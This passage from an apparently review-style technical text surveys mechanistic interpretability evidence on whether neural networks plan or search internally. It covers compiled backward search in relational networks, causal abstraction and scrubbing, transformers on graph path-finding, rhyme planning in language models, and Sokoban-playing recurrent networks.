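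| Tests them against the goal | no | only checks which preconditions hold now | yes |
| Choice depends on comparing the results | no | no | yes |

This definition doesn't require the network to try options one after another, so it includes the compiled backward search. The word "futures" excludes the policy that uses the relation *above*, because that policy also tests candidates, but only against present facts.

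### The argument from compilation

The constructions of Mao and colleagues suggest an argument about trained networks:

1. Some setting of a relational network's weights carries out backward search.
2. A trained network of the same kind acts as if it planned ahead.
3. So the trained network may contain a planner.

The first premise is Theorem 4.1, and the second is observable. The conclusion follows only because "may" makes it so weak. If we replace Theorem 4.1 with Theorem 4.3, which is about rule selectors, we can argue equally well that the network may follow a chain of rules without searching.

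Bayes' rule makes the gap explicit:

odds of search against rule, given the behaviour = prior odds × P(behaviour | search) / P(behaviour | rule)

If both methods would produce the same actions, the last fraction is 1, and observing the behaviour does not change the odds. The theorem affects only the prior odds, and only by removing one reason for setting them to zero.

A stronger argument needs the premise that training on this kind of data tends to produce weights that search. Ye and colleagues' experiments on connectivity show that such a premise can be true for one set of training graphs and false for another. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* points out that training on tic-tac-toe need not produce search, because a few simple rules give perfect play. Search is more plausible where no short rule works, or where the problems vary too much for stored answers.

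We can also rule out some methods using the theory of network size, because a network that is too small for a method can't be using it. Ståhlberg and colleagues' graph network found shortest plans for clearing a block, although it stores one vector per object and none for pairs or larger groups. The search that Mao and colleagues compiled keeps its goal sets in vectors for such groups, so Ståhlberg and colleagues' network doesn't run plain backward search in that form.

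### What experiments would find in a compiled search

Because we know how a compiled network works, we can predict what each kind of evidence would show about it. Suppose a network of breadth 4 runs plain backward search for the goal clear(A). A second tower, with E at the bottom, F on E and G on F, stands beside the tower of A, B, C and D. The right action is unstack(D, C).

Behavioural tests with new goals can count against a rule made only for clearing blocks, but they can't exclude every alternative.

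A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a given fact off a network's activations. They might train one on layer 2 to detect the set on(B, A), clear(B), holding(C), which lies on the way to the plan. The network regresses the goal without using the state. It uses the state only when it checks which sets match. If the goal is clear(A) in every training example, layer 2 therefore holds the same sets wherever the blocks are. The probe's label never changes, so it can't learn to detect the set unless the researchers vary the goal.

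Probes can also recover information that the network itself hasn't computed. The compiled network carries the current state through its layers, and a powerful probe could compute from that state that C will have to move. Such a probe would succeed even on the input, before any search had begun, and it would also succeed on a network that uses *above*. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) recall in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that researchers proposed several remedies, such as measuring how much a probe can memorize or weighing its accuracy against its complexity, but never settled on one.

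*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) lists three conditions for a part of a system to represent something. The part must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information for its task, and it must be possible for the part to misrepresent the thing. A probe tests only the first condition. Testing the other two requires a causal intervention, in which the researcher changes the activations and checks whether the output changes as predicted.

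In the compiled network, a researcher could plant a false candidate by adding the set {holding(G)} to layer 2, in the vector of a group that includes F and G. The rest of the network would then treat any state in which the hand holds G as two actions from the goal. At the next regression, the preconditions for lifting G are all true, so the network finds a match after three regressions, before it reaches the genuine plan at the fifth, and should output unstack(G, F). If the researcher plants the same set at layer 5, the match comes too late and the output should stay the same. This difference would be good evidence of search, because it would show that the network chooses between candidates by their distance from the goal.

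Erasing a genuine candidate takes more edits than planting one, which needed only a single copy. The last set before the match is on(B, A), on(C, B), clear(C), holding(D). The four blocks have 24 possible orders, and each order is a group with its own vector that holds the complete search. Erasing the set from one vector changes nothing because the other 23 still produce the match, so the researcher has to erase it from all 24.

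*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a general result that when several parallel components are each sufficient, disturbing them one at a time identifies only the output, while restoring them one at a time in a disturbed network identifies them all. A failed attempt to disrupt a search is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't run one.

### Testing a whole algorithm

Causal abstraction extends single interventions to a test of a complete algorithm. The researcher writes down an algorithm *H* and a map τ that translates the states of the network *L* into the states of *H*. A second map, ω, translates interventions. In Geiger and colleagues' notation, the algorithm describes the network if

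τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(i))

for every intervention *i* that ω covers. In words, changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change and then running the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network they built by hand. It receives four numbers and outputs "same" if the first two and the last two are both equal pairs or both unequal pairs, as in (3, 3, 5, 5) and (3, 4, 5, 6). The proposed algorithm checks whether each pair is equal and then compares the two answers. For the first pair, the network has one unit for *x*₁ − *x*₂ and one for *x*₂ − *x*₁, with negative values replaced by zero. The two units are equal exactly when the numbers are, so the map assigns the answer "equal" to equal units. Overwriting these units with values from another input has the same effect as overwriting the algorithm's answer for that pair.

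An interchange intervention replaces the activity in part of a network with that part's activity on another input. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these interventions after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts.

On the two towers, swapping features between runs can distinguish a search from a lookup. In a second run, the goal is clear(E) and B is the only block on E. The test copies the layer-2 goal sets from this run into the original one. If the network searches backward, these sets describe ways to clear E wherever the blocks are, and the network matches them with the original state, so it should output unstack(G, F). A network that uses *above* instead marks the block to lift, which is B in the second run. Copying that mark should make the network try to lift B off A, which is impossible because C is on B in the original run.

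Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a method, also called causal scrubbing, for testing a hypothesis about a network. The hypothesis implies that certain activations can be replaced with activations from other inputs without changing the network's behaviour. The researcher makes all these replacements at random and checks whether the behaviour stays the same. For the compiled search, the hypothesis implies that layer 2's goal sets can come from any run with the same goal, and the network does still act correctly after such a replacement. In the lookup network, the same replacement would bring in a mark from another arrangement, and the network would often choose the wrong block. Redwood Research used the method on a small language model that continues repeated patterns and on a model that checks whether parentheses balance.

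Geiger (2025) treats causal scrubbing, activation patching and several other methods as forms of causal abstraction. All of them require a hypothesis to test. An article from the Stanford AI Lab warns that researchers who test the wrong alignment may miss a causal structure that is there. If the test for backward search fails, the network could still be searching forward or storing the goal sets somewhere else.

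Small errors also make the result hard to interpret. If a network clears most towers correctly but mishandles a few, an algorithm that copies all its mistakes will match it better than backward search does. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm, here backward search, may still explain more, because we need it to say that the network misrepresented a particular input.

### When several explanations fit

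Many different explanations of the same small network can pass tests of whether they fit it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examined every circuit in a two-input network, meaning every part that connects the inputs to the output, and found 85 that gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed. On average, each circuit could be read as 535.8 different combinations of logic gates. Starting instead from two candidate algorithms, the paper found 159 ways to map one or the other onto the network with perfect interchange accuracy.

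When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, but only up to four gates.

These counts depend on lenient rules. A circuit only has to reproduce the output, and an interpretation may divide a unit's activity into 0 and 1 in any consistent way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which a stricter test helps. Two units copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Each unit alone reproduces the behaviour, so choosing the smallest explanation leaves a tie between them. If one unit is set to 0 while the input is 1, the full network still outputs 1, but an explanation that includes only that unit predicts 0. Only the explanation with both units gets all such tests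 right.

The 24 copies of the search in the compiled network are a larger version of this example. Any one copy is enough to find the five-action plan, and so is any combination of them, which gives roughly 16.8 million possible explanations. All of these explanations describe a backward search and differ only in where it happens. The network with two inputs is more troubling because its explanations also differ in which algorithm they describe.

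One pragmatic reply is that an explanation is good enough if it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. That may be true for many purposes, but if two explanations meet this standard and only one includes a search, we can't use the standard to decide whether the network searches.

Another reply is that such tiny networks are unrepresentative, but the evidence from larger ones is mixed. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), replacing the examples used to find a circuit with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven choices in the analysis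 and finds that the circuits it compares are not functionally interchangeable, so they differ in more than name.

He and colleagues studied six GPT-2-type language models on sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other and the model has to name the recipient. All six were at least 98.9% accurate. In five of them, which differed only in their random starting weights, exactly one pair of the 144 attention heads was enough to carry the answer. In the sixth, GPT-2 small, no pair was enough and it took three heads.

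He and colleagues also show that a researcher can settle a claim without finding a unique circuit. For example, the claim "at most three heads are enough" is true if at least one set of three works, even if many do. They tested 223 claims about circuits and about a mechanism for refusing requests in language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, and certified 220. For planning, the corresponding aim is to show that every explanation that survives the tests includes a search, even if different explanations place it in different parts of the network.

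### When any explanation fits

Sutter and colleagues found a more basic problem with causal abstraction. Trained networks often spread a variable over many units, so researchers first transform a layer's activations to bring the variable together and then swap it. The usual method trains this transformation, called an alignment map, to make the swaps come out as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any reversible function, every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it, given four further assumptions:

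- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as pieces of text can.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- Every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

Roughly, the map can perform the algorithm's computation itself. Each layer still contains the whole input, so the map can compute the algorithm's variables from it. The map can also translate a changed variable into activations that give the required answer, because every output can be produced by some set of activations.

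A network might look up the top block with *above* but have as many layers as a backward search and carry the whole state and goal through all of them. If it also meets the condition on outputs, then under some map it implements backward search with perfect interchange accuracy. The theorem would not apply to a lookup network that discards the irrelevant towers, because its layers lose information.

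The theorem doesn't show that training would find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether it would, using the task of naming the recipient and Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. With flexible maps, interchange accuracy was perfect even for untrained models with random weights. With linear maps, it roughly followed the model's own progress and came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained.

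The flexible maps worked on new test sentences but failed on names that hadn't occurred in training. A researcher could check for planning in a similar way, by fitting the map on one set of blocks and testing it on others, or fitting it on short towers and testing it on taller ones. They could also fit the same kind of map to an untrained network and see whether it does just as well.

Geiger and colleagues accept that causal abstraction must restrict the maps, and they define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps. They think the choice of class is best considered alongside generalization and prediction. Linear maps are the usual choice, and in 2025 Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that required anything more complex. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store symbols non-linearly. Even linear maps can contribute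 to the measured accuracy, since Sutter and colleagues sometimes found an interchange accuracy higher than the model's own accuracy.

### Networks with a known answer

Researchers can also test their tools on networks whose workings they know. Tracr, a compiler from 2023, turns short programs into transformer weights, so every layer has a known function. A circuit-finding tool should recover the parts the program uses. Researchers could likewise use the compiled backward search to test tools that detect planning, with the rule selector and the lookup as controls that give the same actions.

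Controls of this kind matter because a tool can report an algorithm that a network doesn't implement. A tool tested only on networks that contain a search could pass by always reporting one. Sutter and colleagues' random models are an extreme example. They can't do the task, so they don't implement the algorithm, but the flexible alignment maps indicate that they do.

If a trained network or the question about it is small enough, exhaustive calculation can supply a known answer. He et al. measured the effect of swapping every possible set of hidden units in 30 small recurrent networks. In each of six GPT-2 models, they did the same for all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential attention heads. They could then compare the results of a limited number of experiments with the exact values.

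A method that works on compiled weights may not work on trained ones. In Geiger and colleagues' hand-built network, each variable has its own two units. When researchers trained a network on the same kind of equality task, they could not find the algorithm's variables in separate groups of units. They found them only after rotating the activation space, because training had spread each variable over many units that also served other purposes.

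InterpBench, a collection of test networks from 2024, is meant to come closer to this situation. Its networks are trained to respond to interchange interventions as a chosen program would. Their weights look more like those of ordinary networks, but a person still chose the algorithm.

A network trained only to act well need not use the compiled search's layout. The compiled version reserves an entry for every set of atoms, including impossible sets that require a block to be in two places at once. A trained network might leave out the impossible sets, merge similar ones, or search only a few steps before relying on a learned estimate. It could also search on some problems and follow a rule on others. A tool that looks for one entry per goal set would miss the search in such a network.

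## Backward chaining inside trained transformers

At least one small transformer learned to work backwards from a goal, although its training examples gave every path in the forward direction. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained it to find paths in binary trees, where each node has at most two children. The input lists the tree's links in random order, each as a parent token followed by a child token, and then gives the goal, which is always a leaf (a node without children), and the root. The network has to write the path from the root to the goal without any intermediate text, so it must work out each move within one forward pass.

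The network has six layers with one attention head each, and 1.2 million weights. After training on 150,000 trees with 16 nodes, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. Brinkmann and colleagues' formula gives about 2 × 10²⁰ labelled trees of this size, so the network can't have memorised them.

### Climbing the tree from the goal

In one of their example trees, two long branches leave the root, node 9:

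```
9 → 1 → 5 → 13 → 15 → 0 → 6 → 12 → 10 → 11
9 → 7 → 8 → 14 → 4 → 3 → 2
```

The goal is node 11. The only choice is the first move, to 1 or to 7, because every later node has a single child.

The network finds its next move by working backward from the goal, from child to parent. The head in the first layer copies each parent's label to its child's position, so that one position holds the whole link. It also copies the goal to the last position of the text, where the network predicts the next node. In each later layer, the head looks up the link whose child is the node the previous layer wrote, and copies that link's parent. Brinkmann and colleagues call these heads deduction heads.

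Suppose the network has already reached node 15, five links above the goal. The heads then write these nodes at the last position:

| Layer | Node | Links above the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 15 | 5 |

The right move is to node 0, which layer 5 wrote. Six layers allow only five climbing steps because the first layer just supplies the goal.

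The linear probe results are consistent with the role of the first layer. The table shows the probes' F1 scores, which fall with missed or false detections and reach 1 for a perfect probe.

| What the probe reads | Where | Before layer 1 | After layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole link | position of the child | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| The whole link | position of the parent | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| The goal | positions in the path | 0.03 | 1.00 |

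The parent's position scores poorly because each position can only read earlier ones, and the parent comes before the child.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested the climb with causal scrubbing. If their account is right, the head in layer 4 writes the node three links above the goal, so its output should be the same for any tree with the same node in that position. They replaced each head's output with its output on a different tree where, by their account, it should be the same. For paths of up to five links, the network kept close to 100% of its performance. On longer paths, the account still explained most of what the first four layers do. But replacing the outputs of the heads in the last two layers made the network confidently predict wrong nodes, so those two heads must do something else when the goal is far away.

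Brinkmann and colleagues could read the mechanism directly from the weights in only the first two layers, because in later layers information also passes between heads through the feed-forward parts of the network. They analysed only inputs that list the links from the leaves up to the root, although the network had trained on shuffled lists. Their preliminary observations suggest that other orders lead to similar mechanisms with small variations.

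### What the network does when the goal is too far away

In the example tree, the goal is nine links from the root, too far for five climbing steps. The network gets further by also climbing from several other nodes at once. It stores these extra chains at positions that are no longer in use, such as commas or parent tokens whose label the first layer has already copied.

The starting node of each chain depends mainly on which position holds the chain. For example, one position usually starts from node 6, but switches to another node if 6 is a leaf or hasn't yet appeared in the list. The starting nodes can't depend on the goal, because the goal comes after the list.

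After four layers, the last position in the example holds 11, 10, 12 and 6. Suppose one spare position holds 6, 0, 15 and 13, and another holds 13, 5, 1 and 9. The last two layers could then join the three chains at 6 and 13, which gives the complete path and shows that the first move is to 1.

A probe read the expected chains from the spare positions after layer 4 with an F1 score of 0.93. Brinkmann and colleagues had worked out the expected chains from the network's own attention patterns, so the score is weaker evidence than it may seem. They therefore also replaced the contents of these positions with contents from another tree. The replacement made no difference when the goal was up to four links away, very little at five, and a significant difference beyond that. But the chains weren't the only influence on the longer paths.

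When the chains don't determine which child to choose, the network guesses by favoring one that isn't a leaf. Its last two heads read every link except those that start at the current node. Each link they read lowers the score of its child and raises the score of its parent. For most nodes in the middle of a branch, the two effects roughly cancel. A leaf's score can only fall, because a leaf is never a parent. The heads skip the links that lead to the current node's children, so those children's scores are never lowered, and they rise for children that have children of their own.

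This rule doesn't help at node 9, because it raises the scores of both 1 and 7, neither of which is a leaf. It would help if 7 were a leaf. That happens often on long paths, because they leave few of the 16 nodes for side branches.

### Regression without a choice

Climbing the tree is goal regression in its simplest form. To reach node 11, one must first reach node 10, and to reach node 10, one must first reach node 12. But each node has only one parent, so the network has no alternatives to compare, and the climb is a chain of forced steps rather than a search.

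The additional chains don't change this. They cover other parts of the tree but aren't alternative routes to the goal, and the network only has to find the ones that connect. The guessing rule does compare candidates, but it doesn't use the goal.

Mao and colleagues' compiled network also searches backward from the goal, one regression per round, so both networks need more depth for longer paths. But the compiled network keeps every goal set that regression produces, whereas Brinkmann and colleagues' network keeps one node per step.

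The trained network's climb more closely resembles the method of the compiled network that uses a rule selector and holds one subgoal at a time. In a tree, the links serve as the selector because they identify the only possible previous node. The trained network also has chains that start without regard to the goal, and a guessing rule. Neither compiled network has anything like these. They let the trained network handle longer paths than its depth would otherwise allow, but they also lead to some mistakes.

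Yang and colleagues point out that written steps can replace this use of depth, as they do in their one-layer network.

### Graphs where going backwards involves a choice

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directed graphs without cycles, where a vertex can have several parents as well as several children. The network receives the graph's edges, a start and a goal, and has to output the next vertex on a path from the start to the goal.

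They measure difficulty by the "lookahead", the number of steps one has to search from the start to tell the right branch from the wrong ones. The lookahead is the length of the path to the goal or of the longest wrong branch, whichever is shorter. In the example tree above, the goal is nine links from the root and the wrong branch ends after six, so the lookahead is six.

Saparov and colleagues trained six-layer networks on three kinds of graphs with up to 41 vertices, using 883 million examples for each.

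| Training graphs | Construction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Random links, all pointing the same way along a row of vertices | Low accuracy at larger lookaheads, even some that occurred in training |
| Star | Several chains of equal length lead away from the start, and the goal is at the end of one | Reasonable on balanced graphs, less good on naive ones |
| Balanced | Every lookahead is equally common, with extra vertices and links that make simple rules fail | Nearly perfect on all three kinds |

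Naive graphs usually have a lookahead of only 1 or 2, and larger lookaheads become exponentially rarer, so training includes too few hard examples. Even if hard graphs were common, a network could exploit other regularities, such as the start always being the only vertex without a parent. The balanced graphs therefore include a chain that leads into the start.

A network trained on balanced graphs with lookaheads of up to 12 could also handle lookaheads of 13 and 14, but no larger ones. Training proceeded similarly when Saparov and colleagues expressed the links as sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus".

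### Reconstructing the computation

Brinkmann and colleagues had a particular algorithm in mind when they designed their tests. Saparov and colleagues wanted to recover the steps of the computation before comparing them with any algorithm. For each input, their program does the following:

1. It runs the network and records all activations and attention weights.
2. In the last layer, it sets each attention weight that feeds the answer to zero, and then to a large value. If either change lowers the score of the network's answer enough, it marks the weight as important.
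3. It does the same in the earlier layers, where a weight also counts as important if changing it affects an important weight in the last layer.
4. It changes vertex labels and positions in the input to find out which of them each important weight depends on.
5. Starting from the first layer, it links these operations together. It keeps an operation only if earlier operations could have delivered the information it depends on, and if its result reaches the output.

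Saparov and colleagues then compared these reconstructions with an algorithm they call path-merging. Each vertex stores a set of vertices reachable from it. Suppose vertex 1's set includes 3, and vertex 3's set includes 5. The next layer merges the two sets, so vertex 1's set now also includes 5. This happens for all vertices in parallel, and the sets can double in size with each layer, as in the doubling method for path-finding. Once the set for a child of the start vertex includes the goal, the network can choose that child.

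An example counts as explained if, for every vertex on the path from the start to the goal, an unbroken series of merges carries that vertex's information to the last position in the last layer. The test used 2,000 inputs, 100 for each lookahead. Path-merging explained almost all examples in the networks that had learned the task, but the method didn't find the algorithm in an untrained network with random weights.

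This is good evidence that the merges happen and affect the answer. But the test discards operations that don't fit the algorithm, so the network may also use other methods on some examples, as Saparov and colleagues acknowledge. The test also doesn't replace one stored set with another to check whether the answer changes as path-merging predicts.

The trained networks often merge smaller sets than the largest ones available at that layer, which makes their version of the algorithm less efficient than it could be. Saparov and colleagues explain that the networks had more layers than they needed, so training didn't favor efficient merging. They think this is also why the network trained on lookaheads of up to 12 failed on much larger ones.

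If path-merging is the right account, these networks search. They represent several possible routes at once, and their choice depends on which route leads to the goal. But they don't search backwards from the goal in particular, because they build a set for every vertex. Saparov and colleagues note that each vertex's set could just as well contain the vertices that can reach it.

### Larger networks and larger graphs

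Learning became harder as the graphs grew. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points for each graph size. After 236 million examples, most networks had learned the task on small graphs, but almost none had on the largest. If each layer doubles the number of steps covered, eight layers could in principle cover more than a hundred, so a lack of depth doesn't explain the failures on the largest graphs.

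Making the networks larger didn't help either. On graphs with up to 31 vertices, larger networks more quickly reached a plateau where they still made many mistakes, but the amount of training they needed to get past it had no clear relation to their size. The pattern was the same when the networks represented positions using a method common in current language models.

Saparov and colleagues also trained networks to write out a depth-first search, continuing from the steps so far. Networks with three layers could learn this at every graph size they tested, but learning became harder as the graphs grew. Larger networks learned from fewer examples but needed more computation overall.

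Ye and colleagues' later experiments on undirected graphs support the finding that the training graphs determine what a network learns. They attributed their failures to training on graphs beyond the network's range, but this probably doesn't explain the failures of Saparov and colleagues, whose graphs were within range. Ma and Sojoudi proved that training can find depth-first search, but they fixed half of the mechanism in advance and used graphs of a single size, so their proof doesn't contradict the result about larger graphs.

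The claim that scale doesn't help is less well supported than the account of the algorithm. It rests on small networks trained from scratch on one task, and Saparov and colleagues say that much larger networks, easier examples early in training, or looped transformers might do better.

### Choosing the rhyme first

Researchers have looked for planning in language models using tasks where a later word constrains earlier ones, because these models don't receive a graph with a marked goal. Rhyming couplets are the standard example. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes improvisation, where the model writes the second line word by word and picks a rhyme when it reaches the end, from planning, where it picks the rhyme in advance and writes a line that leads to it.

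In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found evidence of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model Anthropic released in October 2024. They approximated parts of the model with 30 million "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable concept such as a particular word. They then traced which features strengthen which others, and tested the resulting hypotheses by changing activations in the original model.

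After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a line ending in "like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. Adding a feature for "green" from another poem could make the line end in "green". These changes affected the ending only when made at the line break.

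The planned word also influenced the words before it. The researchers traced the choice of "like" and found that the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model changed the words leading up to the end of the line to suit "habit".

In a random sample of 25 poems, adding the "rabbit" or "green" feature at the line break made the model end the line with that word in 70% of cases. This could happen even when the word broke the rhyme. For example, after a first line that ended in "light", adding "green" produced a line about a meadow's "verdant green".

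Lindsey and colleagues present such cases as proof that the mechanism exists, but do not claim to know how common it is. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the researchers may have failed to find features for the planned words. More generally, their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter.

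### Tests on open models

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning, which it calls "forward planning" and "backward planning", though neither term refers to the direction of a search. Forward planning requires an internal representation that causes the model to write a particular word later. Backward planning requires the same representation to cause the model to write earlier words that prepare for that word.

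One of their examples shows why both conditions matter. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and that representation may cause it to write "Austin" two words later. But the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so the representation of "Austin" doesn't need to affect that choice.

The experiments used Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In the simplest task, the model continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "a" or "an", and needs "an" because the next word should be "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. In those cases, removing the features for the planned word made the model less likely to choose "an", and strengthening them where it had failed made it more likely to. Neither change had much effect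 when the right answer was "a", the more common word.

Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether the "accountant" features simply raise the score of "an" directly. When they blocked all indirect effects, changing these features had much less influence, so the planned word acts partly through other features, such as those that choose between "a" and "an".

On couplets, by contrast, the 14-billion-parameter model usually started the second line with little planning, though it completed about 60% of them with an exact rhyme. Near the end of the second line, it retrieved the sound it had to rhyme with from the end of the first. Steering the features for that sound towards a different sound made the larger models produce the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which is evidence of forward planning.

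Hanna and Ameisen tested for backward planning by removing the last word from both the original and the steered line, then steering the model towards the new rhyme as it completed each one. The new rhyme was about equally likely after either line, so the words that steering had changed in the middle didn't prepare for it any better than the original words did. In a small minority of couplets, the larger models had features for a specific coming word, such as "night" before "in the night". Adding such features to ordinary stories sometimes produced a whole phrase that led to the word.

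Other researchers tested more models with simpler methods. Maar and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, steered many models and could change the rhyme of a couplet or the answer to a question. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked where in the text the relevant information is, comparing models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families with up to 70 billion parameters.

In the largest model of each family, a linear probe could predict the coming rhyme much better from the activations at the line break than from those at the first word of the second line. This result alone doesn't establish that the three models plan the rhyme there. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme, in up to 63% of its continuations. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had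 almost no effect at any layer, but changing the activations at the last word of the first line did change the rhyme.

In Gemma-3-27B, the information moves from the last word to the line break around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced this to five attention heads. Replacing any one of them had no measurable effect, but replacing the information that all five carry from the last word changed the rhyme in 57% of continuations. These estimates are rough because they come from five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each. They also concern the sound of the rhyme, so they don't show that the model had chosen a particular word or written towards it.

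These results concern other models, so they make Lindsey and colleagues' finding harder to generalise but don't refute it. Hanna and Ameisen found that both kinds of planning improve with model size, and that forward planning develops first. They suggest that ordinary training puts little pressure on models to plan, because it supplies the correct previous words even when the model would have chosen badly. Reinforcement learning on a model's own text might create more pressure, since the model must continue from its own mistakes.

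### How far this is backward search

The language-model results are "backward" in the sense that a later word influences earlier ones. Goal regression from "rabbit" would also require working out what could come directly before that word, then what could come before that, and so on back to the line break. Lindsey and colleagues found something like one such step, from "rabbit" to a comparison. They didn't report a series of steps, or the model choosing among several ways of leading up to "rabbit".

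The model represented "rabbit" and "habit" at the same time, but these are alternative goals, not alternative routes to one goal. The model may simply output whichever word is more strongly represented. Evidence of search would have to show that the model computed how to reach each word and that its choice depended on the results.

One way to test for search would be to make the preferred word unreachable, perhaps by restricting the second line's vocabulary so that nothing could lead naturally to "rabbit". A model that searches should then give up "rabbit" at the line break, before writing the second line. But a model could also do this without searching, if it had learned which words suit which restrictions. Researchers would also have to find the failed attempts to reach "rabbit" in the activations, and show that changing a failed attempt into a successful one makes the model return to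 "rabbit".

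## Planning inside networks that play Sokoban and chess

Planning is easier to look for in Sokoban than in rhyming couplets, because the board shows the target squares and a plan is a sequence of pushes. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a network on the game without building in a planner or a model of the rules, and argued from its behaviour that it had learned to plan. Later researchers found the network's plans in its activations, then worked out from its weights how it builds them.

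### A network that does better when it waits

The network, DRC(3,3), runs its three layers three times before every move, for a total of nine layers of computation. Each layer's hidden state has 32 numbers for each square of the board. The layer updates them from that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere. The network therefore resembles an ordinary graph network whose objects are the squares, although it also receives a summary of the whole board. Unlike Mao and colleagues' policies, it carries its hidden state over to the next move, so a search could continue after the worker has started walking.

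In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues retrained the network by reinforcement learning on 900,000 levels. The reward was +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing a box off a target, +10 for finishing a level, and −0.1 for every move. Each board is 10 × 10 squares, including the outer wall, and has four boxes and four targets. Any box may go on any target.

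Guez and colleagues had noticed that the network solves more levels if it first processes the same board repeatedly while its moves have no effect. Six of these waiting steps raise the solve rate by 4.7%, and levels with long solutions benefit most. On levels that the network solved only with the extra steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four moves too early without them.

Even when it isn't forced to wait, the trained network sometimes moves the worker in a loop without touching a box, although every move reduces the reward. Most of these loops seem to serve as thinking time. Most start within the first five moves, and making the network wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early loops. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced a loop with the same number of waiting steps, at least the next 30 moves were the same as those after the loop in at least 60% of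 the levels.

This behaviour still fits more than one method. A network that follows a single chain of subgoals would also do better with more time, because it could follow the chain further.

### Reading and changing the plan

Two groups used probes to look for the plan at about the same time. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained their own network of this design. For each square, one probe predicts the direction in which the worker will next push a box off it, if ever, and another predicts the direction from which the worker will next step onto it. Both probes use only the 32 numbers stored at that square, and both did far better than probes that use the board directly. The predicted pushes usually form connected routes from boxes to targets.

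In the 2024 study, a similar probe predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 moves ahead. In both studies, the decoded plan became more accurate while the network waited.

To test whether the network uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They changed the activations to mark the squares on the short route as "never" and the start of the long route with the direction to follow. They counted a test as a success if the network then solved the level by the long route. The table compares changes based on the probes with random changes of similar size.

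| Route and type of change | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker's route, from the probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Worker's route, random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, from the probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

These were simple levels made for the purpose. On about 24,000 situations from hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues could change the direction of a push in 49.3% of cases on average. The change often failed when the new push would have trapped the box against a wall. In 82.5% of cases, at least one of the three other directions worked. For the worker's own steps, the corresponding figures were 7.1% and 20.7%.

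The network has a plan and acts on it, but improving a single plan over time isn't search. The 2024 study defined search as producing several plans, evaluating them and selecting the best. It found no sign that the network held several plans at once, and a probe for the value of each plan failed. The researchers concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search explicitly. Bush and colleagues leaned the other way. In their pictures of decoded plans, routes grow from the boxes and the targets at the same time, and the network drops routes that turn out to be blocked. They compared this to a parallel search from both ends, but supported the comparison only with examples.

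### How the paths grow

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, resolved much of this disagreement by examining the weights. They looked at each of the network's 96 channels, where a channel holds one number for every square of the board. In 59 of them, which they call path channels, the numbers mark future movements and can be read without a probe. For example, a high number at a square in a "push right" channel means that a box there will go right.

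The network builds a path in four stages. Suppose a corridor has squares numbered 1 to 7 from left to right, with a box on 1 and the target on 7.

1. **Starting.** The weights that read the board mark "push right" at the box, on square 1, and beside the target, on square 6. A box pushed right from 6 lands on the target.
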